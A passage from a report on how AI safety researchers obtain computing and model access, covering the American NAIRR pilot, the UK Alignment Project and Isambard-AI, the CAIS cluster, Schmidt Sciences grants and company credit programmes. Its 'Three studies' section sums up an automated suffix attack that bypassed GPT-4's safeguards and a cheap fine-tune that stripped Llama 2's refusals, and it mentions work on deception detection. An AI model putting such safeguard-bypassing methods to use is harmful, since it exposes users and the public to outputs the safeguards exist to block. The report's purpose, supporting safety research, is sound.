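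#### Summit's share

The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied 87.5 per cent of the capacity. It had more than 27,500 GPUs, each with about a sixth of the speed CSET assumed for an H100. Only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine could apply for it, which meant running one job across some 5,500 GPUs. Few academic groups have code that can do this. Summit was also due to close in October 2024, nine months after the pilot opened.

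The other five systems together had about 0.47 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per second, or 625 H100-equivalents on CSET's conversion. Frontera, the second largest, got much of its speed from 17,000 CPUs, which researchers rarely use to train AI models. The part of the pilot useful to a typical safety project in 2024 was therefore a share of a few hundred H100-equivalents.

### Capacity after Summit

Summit is not on Michael and colleagues' January 2026 list, but several centres had added H100s by then. The table counts the GPUs in the federally funded systems, and its last column compares peak speeds with that of the server version of the H100.

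| Chip | Systems and numbers | Total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Vista 608, DeltaAI 456, Expanse 136, Bridges-2 80, Anvil 80 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| A100 | Delta 400, Jetstream-2 360, Anvil 64, Lonestar6 48, PATh at least 32 | 904 | 285 |
| V100 | Bridges-2 264, Expanse 208 | 472 | 60 |
| A40 | Delta 400 | 400 | 60 |
| RTX 5000 | Frontera 360 | 360 | 30 |

The total is about 1,800 H100-equivalents. On the same measure, CSET's 2024 figure is 3,800 with Summit and about 480 without it. The capacity that most academics can use has therefore nearly quadrupled, although the overall total has halved. The new total leaves out company clouds and a few systems with unusual chips, such as Voyager in San Diego, which has 336 Intel AI processors. The new total is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

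Like CSET's figure, 1,800 is an upper limit, because these machines have other users. Many of those users are researchers who came through ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on NSF-funded computers in all fields of science. ACCESS requires no earlier grant and covers some of the same systems as the NAIRR pilot. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for example, used DeltaAI through two ACCESS allocations, along with two clusters at Carnegie Mellon University. Counting only the papers that credit NAIRR therefore understates what public machines contribute to research on language models.

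The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) is building a much larger machine, Horizon, which Bates expected to start work in 2026 with 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera. Frontera performs about 0.17 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per second by CSET's figures, so a hundredfold increase would be roughly 17 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or nearly ten times the systems in the table. The comparison is loose because manufacturers often quote AI speeds in low precision, which can inflate them several times over. NSF has not announced how much of Horizon will go to NAIRR users.

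### Why requests and supply cannot simply be divided

Antypas reported more than 150 requests in the first call, which closed on 1 March 2024. That May, NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects, 27 on NSF's machines and eight on the department's. NCSA said most of the 27 had received time on Delta, which it runs. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software and is one of the pilot's partners, reported in *One Year In* that researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the pilot's first annual meeting in February 2025.

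Neither a quarter nor 3 per cent (CSET's 3.3 million hours divided by 100 million) is a good estimate of the share of demand the pilot could meet. The first gives all requests equal weight, although reviewers turn some down because the plan is weak or the team isn't ready, and more machines would not have helped those applicants. Others may have succeeded a few months later, when the pilot offered many more systems. Bates counted more than 150 awards by October 2024.

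The second compares different periods, since CSET took its hours from the June 2024 list of projects and the 100 million figure runs to early 2025. It also adds up hours on very different chips. In an hour, one of Frontera's RTX 5000 cards does less than a tenth of the work of an H100. Requests have no upper limit and the committee can reduce an award, so researchers have some reason to ask for more than they need. A project that applies twice may also count twice.

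Requests can also understate demand. Researchers who expect to be turned down may not apply, and those who don't know how to write a computing estimate may give up. One respondent to the survey that Antypas presented wrote of their university's machines, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." People in that position might not ask for a million hours even if they could use them.

A rough calculation still suggests that the shortage is real. The 3,496 GPUs in the table could supply at most 30.6 million GPU-hours a year, if they ran constantly and had no other users. Researchers requested more than three times that amount in the first year. OpenMined instead interprets the 100 million hours requested as a sign that computing power is available and data is the problem, but requests show only how much computing power researchers wanted. The pilot could settle the question by publishing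 how many hours well-reviewed proposals requested and how many they received.

At the annual meeting, David Bau of the inference fabric argued that NAIRR should be a foundation for a shared research ecosystem, not "a shopping bag for GPUs". Groups that share one copy of a large model, as they do on the fabric, leave more GPUs for projects that have to train their own.

### Who gets the time

OpenMined reports that 69 per cent of requests came from R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research. Another 22 per cent came from other universities and colleges, and 5 per cent from nonprofits. The R1 share is slightly lower than the three-quarters of time on national machines that Allen and Taufer found went to the most research-intensive universities. But OpenMined's figure counts requests rather than hours, so if R1 universities also make larger requests, their share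 of the pilot's hours is higher than 69 per cent.

Some of the concentration comes from the review criteria. Reviewers favour experienced teams that can show tests at a similar scale, which are easy to run for a group that already has a good cluster. To try to counter this, the pilot runs monthly office hours and offers a start-up route that gives other groups somewhere to test. It also grew from 40 states in early 2025 to all 50 by September 2026, when *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the total at about 900 research teams and educators. NSF reports over 800 research projects.

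### From pilot to permanent resource

In its 2023 plan, the task force estimated that a full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, leaving about $58 million a year for running the organisation. Antypas noted in April 2024 that Congress had appropriated no money for NAIRR. The pilot has instead relied on donations and on machines that NSF and other agencies had already paid for.

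In September 2026, NSF took the first large step towards making NAIRR permanent by awarding $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with TACC. The centre will run a national website for applications, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a lasting service. Bruch lists interpretability, security and trust as one of NAIRR's four goals, alongside faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and wider use of public and private resources.

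The award provides $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force's plan left for operations, and does not pay for chips. That amount would rent around 3 million GPU-hours a year, roughly the number in the pilot's first awards. Better coordination may still be worth more than those GPU-hours to researchers who currently wait up to three months for an answer.

New hardware is more likely to come from a separate programme. On 4 August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities work with state and local governments, companies and charities to expand access to computing. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a server with eight A100s at just under $200,000, so $100 million would buy about 4,000 of those chips. The hubs will buy fewer with NSF's money, since the programme also pays for training staff, but their partners may add funds.

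#### The CREATE AI Act

NSF can run a pilot on its own authority, but a later director could end it. The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, but it did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced another in March 2025, and the committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. By early September the bill had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). Four senators from both parties have reintroduced a companion bill.

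Obernolte told the committee that rising costs could leave advanced research "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He is also drafting a broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would combine NAIRR with a much more divisive proposal, a federal override of many state AI laws. This could bring NAIRR to a vote sooner or cause it to fail with the rest of the bill.

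The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which the committee approved, directs NSF's director to establish NAIRR only if the director judges the pilot a success. It does not define success or specify an amount of funding. At the same meeting, the committee approved $20 million a year for the government's centre for AI standards, which Obernolte called insufficient.

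The text gives safety research no priority. Its three aims are to advance AI research, develop the skills of American workers and expand research capacity. It mentions safety in the training for new users and in the rules for reviewing NAIRR's resources, so NSF can choose whether to favour safety projects.

The bill would also let NSF charge for access. NSF would have to keep a free tier, sized according to the budget and demand, and could sell additional time at cost. Most interpretability and testing projects would probably fit within any reasonably sized free tier, but safety groups that train models from scratch would be among the first to pay.

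## Computing power reserved for safety research: the UK Alignment Project and the Center for AI Safety cluster

Two schemes accept only safety research, whereas on the American pilot a study of deception in language models competes for GPUs with work on batteries and permafrost. The first is the Alignment Project, a fund that can add cloud computing credit to its grants. It is run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The second is run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco that gives researchers free time on a cluster of 256 GPUs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, contributes to the Alignment Project and sends its own grantees to the CAIS cluster.

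### The Alignment Project's backers and terms

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million when it announced the first awards early in 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute lists sixteen backers, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Schmidt Sciences and several venture funds.

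The fund pays for research on how to build systems that do not attempt dangerous actions (alignment) and how to stop systems that do (control). Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million. A grant can combine cash for salaries and expenses, credit for cloud computing or for companies' models, and regular contact with a researcher at the institute. Private investors may also back projects with commercial potential.

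Some of the terms suit universities badly. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, so a university has to cover the costs first unless the support comes as cloud credit. Work should start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records an applicant's objection that this leaves no time to hire anybody. The institute recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. A group that has to recruit a researcher first will not get far in four months with a study that trains several models.

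### How the institute chose 60 projects

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from eight countries according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, so funding can be very hard to get even when it is reserved for safety research.

First-stage applicants to the Alignment Project had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would deliver and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team. Unlike the American pilot, the project did not require a detailed estimate of GPU-hours. It also invited people new to the subject, so an economist who had never trained a model could win a grant.

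Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned by the institute. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment without the sponsors. A supercomputer centre can help a team estimate its GPU-hours, but seldom has staff who can point out that a planned test for deception would also flag honest mistakes.

The disadvantage is that the institute decides what counts as alignment research. On a general-purpose machine, a researcher whose proposal does not fit one priority area can try another. Each backer of the Alignment Project may also score applications by its own criteria. In principle, this lets an AI company decline to fund a study that might embarrass it, though another backer could still fund it.

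### How much computing the grants bring

At the launch, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credit. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also names Anthropic as a supplier of computing resources. Neither the institute nor AWS appears to have published how much credit the 60 projects received or used.

At the €2 per GPU-hour used earlier, £5 million buys about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or 48,000 per project if divided equally. That is close to the 50,000 hours that Hegde's group received on Delta. The true figure is probably lower, because the £5 million was a ceiling and the credit also has to cover storage.

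The 60 projects are unlikely to split the computing equally. One, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, uses the theory of incentives to study how to design rules for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Most of that work needs little computing. Two other projects depend on computing, although the institute gives no GPU-hour figures for either.

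Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the rule for how each step of training adjusts a model's weights. With today's optimisers, nobody can reliably predict which solution a training run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed the new one, Energy Conserving Descent, so that its solutions follow a known probability distribution. If that holds for language models, a developer could estimate in advance how likely a run is to produce a misaligned model, and adjust the training to reduce that risk. The team will also test whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones, makes training faster.

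Checking a prediction about probabilities requires many training runs. The billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* each took 66 hours on one H200, so a hundred of them would take 6,600 GPU-hours. A hundred 6.9-billion-parameter models like those of O'Brien and colleagues would take 1.56 million GPU-hours, more than half of what the AWS credit could buy for all recipients combined. The team will therefore probably have to test the theory on small models and check whether the results hold on a few larger ones.

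LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web text comes from and how far to trust it, so that the model learns to separate fact from opinion and picks up fewer bad habits from human writing. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it pursues its own goals.

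Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adding documents to its training text. Testing whether labels on the training text also change behaviour would probably require training several models from scratch. Four runs of the size they used would cost about €160,000 at the same price, nearly a third of the average Alignment Project grant.

### Isambard-AI and the other public machines

British researchers can also apply for time on the AI Research Resource, a set of government-funded supercomputers. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU, so the machine provides roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents. That is about three times the combined total of the federally funded systems in the American pilot, and about 0.3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

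Until October 2026, the other machine available was Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). On 15 October, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, replaced Dawn on its main academic route with Zenith, a new Cambridge system built with AMD and Dell. *Dawn*, published by the University of Cambridge, still describes both machines as part of the resource.

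Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out three routes:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and developers in the government's priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

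None of the routes includes funding, and none reserves computing time for safety research or for the AI Security Institute. The institute says its staff have substantial computing resources, but it does not offer academics a share of public computing time through the Alignment Project.

#### Gateway

UKRI's delivery team gives each Gateway application a light review, releases GPU-hours every two weeks and aims to have successful applicants on the machine within a month of applying. A comparable full request to the American pilot can take more than three months. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists resistance to adversarial attacks and clearer explanations of a model's decisions among the suitable topics, so many safety projects would qualify. Applicants also have to explain how their work supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or another policy priority,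 which is easier for a study of medical AI than for one of sycophancy.

Ten thousand GPU-hours over three months is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously, which is ample for most studies of a model's behaviour or internals. A team that has used 90 per cent of its hours can request another 5,000, for 15,000 in all, slightly less than O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one model.

#### AI Open Access

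Groups that train several models have to use the AI Open Access route, whose latest call closed on 17 July 2026. That call had about 8 million GPU-hours to award, a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of constant use. This was enough for five projects if each requested the maximum, or 160 if each requested the minimum.

*AI open access call* (2026) gave priority to engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, but not to safety. A safety group could have applied under scientific discovery, which covered new algorithms, but would have had to present its work as a contribution to science in general.

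Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals. A safety proposal could therefore have gone to a fusion physicist and a drug researcher, who can judge whether the plan is clear and the computing estimate sensible but may not know which safety questions remain open. UKRI can also pause projects when urgent national work needs the machine. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million GPU-hours each on the same system, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

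On both academic routes, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and can draw at random among those of similar quality. On the Gateway route, it gives priority to newcomers within the top tier. The draws would allow a comparison of what winners and losers later produced, but UKRI does not appear to have announced one.

### The Center for AI Safety cluster

CAIS opened its cluster in February 2023. It has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, in servers that CAIS rents from Oracle's cloud. Its peak speed is about that of 80 H100s, or less than 2 per cent of Isambard-AI's. Fast connections between the servers let one job run across several of them, which many university clusters do not support.

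According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*, the cluster is free to use, but only for research on machine learning safety or other work with a convincing link to safety. The limit is fairly loose in practice. The results that CAIS highlights include a method for detecting malicious Android apps and a collection of insecure code for training programs that find software flaws.

A professor or other lead researcher asks the administrators for access, and each approved member of the group gets an account. Users then submit jobs to a scheduler, which sends them to the GPU servers, according to *Getting Started* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Storage was harder to share. Steven Basart, who leads research and development at CAIS, told WEKA, which sells the cluster its storage software, that one user had unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data during a training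 run. CAIS then introduced quotas and stopped researchers from keeping duplicate copies of common datasets. WEKA's *Center for AI Safety* claims that the change cut storage costs by 90 per cent, but it is marketing material and may show the product at its best.

#### Users and papers

The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that about 200 people had used its cluster for 63 projects and 32 papers by November 2023. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) counted around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024. The papers had more than 4,000 citations in total.

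In a survey of users, 70 per cent of the groups that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 per cent said it had significantly speeded up their work. CAIS did not state how many groups replied, and people who depend on a free service have a reason to praise it. Still, the answers are more useful than a count of papers because they address what would have happened without the cluster.

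The cluster mostly served strong departments. The professors CAIS names as users work at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Named users also include David Bau's group at Northeastern, which runs the National Deep Inference Fabric. CAIS also uses the cluster, and CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored several of the listed papers.

#### Three studies

Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used the cluster for a 2023 automated attack that bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. Their program adds a string of apparently meaningless text to a harmful request, then uses gradients from open-weight models to find changes to it that make the models more likely to comply. The strings often worked on closed models whose gradients the team had not seen.

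Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to remove its safeguards. For a few hundred dollars, they reduced the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. At about $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly 100 to 200 GPU-hours, which four GPUs would supply within about two days. Failed attempts and tests before the final version would have taken more, but the cluster probably helps a project like this mainly by providing enough GPUs to hold a large model in their combined memory.

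Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Alex Chan and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. Honest and lying models answer these questions differently enough for the detector to tell them apart, and it also worked in situations it had not been trained on. Unlike Luikham's probes, it needs only the model's replies, so it can also be used on closed models.

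#### Whether it still runs

The cluster is probably still running, but few new groups can join. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. The application form for everyone else, Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed. The user guide was online in July 2026, and Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* still featured the cluster in November. CAIS has published no count of users or papers since the end of 2024, so activity may have fallen since then.

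Its chips are also ageing. A single copy of Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 in 16-bit precision would take up at least four of the cluster's 32 servers.

### Compute that comes with a Schmidt Sciences grant

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Grantees could also use the Center for AI Safety cluster and get API access from OpenAI. This combination suits safety research because a team can develop a test on an open-weight model it fully controls and then try it on a closed one.

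One of the grants went to Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who is building a virtual environment for automatic attacks on AI systems and agents. The project will examine how much model access each level of evaluation requires, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*. The papers on access discussed at the start rely mostly on argument and collected examples, so a direct measurement would be valuable.

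The 2026 call was larger. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for one to three years. Applicants could ask for money to buy compute or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines, and could also get API credits and help from professional software engineers. Universities and nonprofits worldwide could submit proposals until 17 May. A separate pilot programme, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, offered $300,000 to $1 million, with similar support, for work on methods that detect and reduce deception in language models.

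Schmidt Sciences decides on funding and GPU time together. Researchers seeking a normal grant often have to apply elsewhere for GPU time, and may get one without the other. A single decision avoids this problem, but a rejected applicant gets neither.

### What each supported researcher costs

The available figures measure different things, so they allow only a loose comparison:

| Scheme | Supported | Total cost | Average | What the average covers |
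|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 projects | £27 million | £450,000 per project | Salaries, expenses and compute |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 awards | 27 projects | $10 million | $370,000 per project | The grant, with CAIS and OpenAI access on top |
| CAIS cluster to the end of 2024 | About 350 researchers | About $8 million (estimate) | $23,000 per researcher | GPU time |
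| Gateway route | One project | €20,000 at most | €20,000 per project | GPU time |

The £27 million may include the AWS credit. If so, the average cash grant was closer to £370,000.

CAIS does not publish the cost of its cluster. The estimate uses Khandelwal and colleagues' price of $650,000 to reserve an eight-A100 server from Amazon for five years, or $130,000 a year. For 32 servers this comes to $4.2 million a year, or about $8 million over the 23 months from February 2023 to December 2024. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts the whole organisation's budget at $7.2 million in the 2024 filing year. Since $4.2 million would be well over half of that, CAIS may have paid less, perhaps because it got a discount or began with fewer servers.

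On the same assumptions, each paper cost about $73,000 in GPU time. This does not mean the cluster is more efficient than the Alignment Project, because the project's grants mostly have to cover staff, while other sources pay the salaries of the cluster's users.

Comparing the cluster with the Gateway route is more useful, because both provide only machine time. Over those 23 months, the cluster could supply about 12,000 GPU-hours per researcher. Early projects had about three researchers each, so each project could get about 39,000 hours. Counting two A100 hours as one H100 hour, that equals about 19,500 hours on Isambard-AI, or two Gateway awards. British safety researchers can therefore get a similar amount from a general-purpose machine within months, without having to show that their work is about safety. Reserved clusters matter more in countries where the public machines are small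 or the wait is long.

### Dependence on a few funders

CAIS rents its cluster, so it would have to switch the machines off within months if it lost its income, whereas a university that buys servers can keep using them for years after the grant ends. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS from US tax filings for 2023 and 2024. Of this, $9.2 million, or 71 per cent, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Impala reports that CAIS did not rely on any single funder for half or more of its revenue in the 2024 filing year. Both can be true, because the two large grants date from 2023 and the filings leave out gifts from individuals. CAIS seems to have depended heavily on one foundation when the cluster opened and less so afterwards.

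Users depend more immediately on Schmidt Sciences, because new outside groups can get access to the cluster only through its grants. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the Alignment Project. A researcher whose approach does not appeal to Schmidt Sciences' reviewers could still win an Alignment Project grant, but would have one fewer source of reserved compute.

Some experts also have ties to more than one funder. Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University both advise the Alignment Project and received Schmidt Sciences grants in 2025. Bengio founded LawZero, and Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, helped develop the 2023 attack on GPT-4. The institute assigned the advisers to guide the fund's direction and left the assessment of proposals to reviewers and a moderation board. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes unconventional ideas less likely to find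 support anywhere.

The Alignment Project was interrupted despite having many funders. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants, it planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it expects to run other academic grants. One of its other funds offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000, which would pay for a researcher and some computing but rarely for a series of training runs. A doctoral student who began in 2025 might see only one full round of the project before having to choose a thesis topic.

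Public supercomputers have steadier funding. The British government expects to have invested more than £350 million in its two AI clusters by 2030, and it has promised to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by then. Safety researchers risk being left out, however, because the government sets the priorities, and its latest large call did not include safety research.

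## Company programmes that give outside researchers access to closed models

Public supercomputers can run only models whose weights a researcher can obtain. Anyone who wants to study Claude or the models behind ChatGPT has to go through Anthropic or OpenAI, either as a paying customer or through a programme that covers the cost. These were the main programmes in late 2026:

| Programme | What it grants | Who qualifies | Place of safety research |
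|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credit for 12 months | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Among the main topics |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields of science and engineering | No priority |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credit, about $1,000 by an older account | Safety and alignment researchers | The whole purpose |
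| Claude team plan for scientists | Free seats for a year, or larger ones at $15 a month | Heads of research groups at universities and nonprofits | No priority |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 of API credit per project | Any researcher | No priority |

Only two of the five exist for research on AI itself, and they seem to give the least per project.

### Credit for studying the models

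According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff check that a proposal fits the programme's priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. They review applications in March, June, September and December, and credit arrives four to six weeks later. A student who just misses a round can wait about four months for credit, slightly longer than for the American NAIRR pilot. OpenAI particularly encourages people with little funding to apply.

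OpenAI's description of its Researcher Access Program on its grants portal, last updated in February 2025, lists interpretability and robustness as topics alongside alignment, fairness and misuse. The list in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, from a June 2026 copy, omits interpretability and robustness. API credit was never well suited to interpretability, which usually requires access to a model's internals. The newer list adds economic impacts and human–AI interaction, so the programme now also suits economists who measure AI's effect on jobs.

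How much testing $1,000 buys depends on the model's price. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it covers 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. A harmful answer that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts would appear about once in that sample, too rarely to estimate its rate. The 1.56 billion tokens in the large test described at the start would cost $15,600. The grant is enough for a pilot study or a modest comparison of models, and researchers who need more can apply again.

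Anthropic reserves its External Researcher Access Program for AI safety and alignment research. In 2024, according to an early version of the programme's page, applicants emailed Anthropic a two- or three-sentence research plan and could expect a reply within a few business days. Anthropic later began reviewing applications monthly, probably because it receives thousands each month, a figure reported in its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* The $1,000 figure in the table comes from *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older overview that also mentions some larger awards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the programme.

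Both companies also run fellowships for safety research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellowship provides funding, mentoring and compute, and that its fellows usually publish their work. A fellowship suits someone between degrees better than a professor who wants to keep a group working on one question for years.

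### Seats and credit for scientists

The programmes for scientists in general are much larger. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (July 2026), OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, beginning with 10,000 at selected institutions. Each approved researcher could invite four collaborators, who counted towards the total, so the programme might reach only 20,000 research groups.

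OpenAI's free ChatGPT access for academics was roughly equivalent to its $200-a-month plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). A year of that plan would have cost a full team of five $12,000, twelve times the largest grant available for studying the models' safety. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, researchers approved after 16 November 2026 get seats on Plus, a cheaper plan. The maximum team size has fallen from five to three, but collaborators can now come from other institutions.

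Eligible fields range from biology to computer science and mathematics. A computer scientist who works on AI safety qualifies, but a philosopher or lawyer in the same area does not. The seats are more useful for using ChatGPT as a research tool, such as to write analysis code or search the literature, than for studying the model itself. Testing the model usually means automatically sending thousands of prompts to a fixed version, which is much easier through the API.

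Anthropic announced its team plan for scientists in August 2026 with 10,000 seats and says it intends to go well beyond that number. At the same time, it raised the maximum AI for Science credit from $20,000 over six months to $50,000 per project and invited applications from outside biology. The older terms already included computer science, so a safety project could apply. Reviewers judge scientific merit, potential impact and feasibility, and under the official rules Anthropic can choose recipients at its "sole discretion".

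The companies can evidently afford to give researchers more than $1,000. OpenAI's academic seats are part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside scientific research through 2027. The safety grants may be small because safety research can produce unflattering papers, whereas helping a chemist brings a future customer and good publicity for AI. Or OpenAI may simply not have raised an old limit.

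### What happens after an award

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined what programmes disclose about how recipients start using their seats and credits. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, recorded the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified because they offered frontier models or AI computing to academics, published their terms, and were still taking applications or planned another round. They include the five in the table above, an Anthropic programme for verified life scientists, the NAIRR pilot, and credit schemes in Toronto, in Connecticut and at Stanford.

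Two separate passes, each assisted by an AI model, then coded the ten programmes on ten points. Lavinda had expected to find hidden requirements, such as steps that only a university's administration could complete, but the passes found only three across all the programmes. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. They disclosed much less about what follows:

| What the public terms left out | Programmes, of ten |
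|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Who is responsible for how the team uses the access | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
| A clear path from award to use without further approval by the institution | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

Axios reported in July that OpenAI's academic seats last a year, and the July copy of the AI for Science help page listed a six-month duration for its credit. Both programmes are among the six counted as missing a duration, so the count measures how clearly programmes publish their terms more than whether they have any.

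The last row is the least reliable. The two passes assigned the same code in only five programmes, with a kappa of 0.275 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The row also combines confirmed barriers with possible and unclear ones. Both passes rely on AI models, which may misread a page in the same way, so even their perfect agreement on duration is limited evidence that the codes are correct.

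Lavinda, who led the research team, also followed one award at an American university whose policy requires staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace and asked whether supervised students could use it with public data. The system created a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive answer 18 days later or by the time the paper appeared.

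One case shows that such a delay can happen, but not how common it is. Lavinda was both applicant and author, and holds access through one of the programmes studied. The 18 days are much shorter than the waits for public supercomputers, but they use up 5 per cent of a one-year award. A safety group could face a longer delay if it explained in its request that students would try to make the model write harmful text.

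Lavinda suggests that companies report how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes and how many are still in use after 90 days. These figures would be easy to collect, since the companies run the accounts.

### What the access permits

API credit gives researchers the same access as ordinary customers, which is mostly black-box. Under the July terms for AI for Science, Anthropic provides no fine-tuning. Anthropic had a preview of fine-tuning on Amazon's cloud, but the programme's credit did not cover it. OpenAI's credit can be used on any of its public models, and Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. None of the five programmes includes internal access. *AI labs can boost external safety research* reports that Anthropic made an individual exception to give one outside researcher deeper access. No company appears to have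 taken up the proposal to host its own models on the inference fabric's design.

The companies loosen their safeguards for some people they have checked. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, a letter of 2 September 2026, Anthropic tells a software firm that it will no longer block common security work, such as testing a system by trying to break into it. The approval covers a single account. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted models for selected institutions that already have a service agreement.

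These arrangements serve professionals who need a model as a tool. None of the programmes above has an equivalent application form for someone who wants to study how the same unfiltered model behaves. Still, the vetting shows that companies can identify an applicant, approve a specific purpose and adjust the safeguards on one account, which is most of what a safety researcher would need.

### Terms of use and account bans

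Many safety tests consist of trying to make a model break its developer's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its services, including through another company's cloud. Anthropic says on its AI for Science page that red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, "plays a crucial role in improving AI safety", but that participants get no exemption from the policy. Its enforcement team acts when the rate of violations in an account's prompts passes a set limit, so researchers who get better at finding dangerous prompts also become more likely to lose their accounts.

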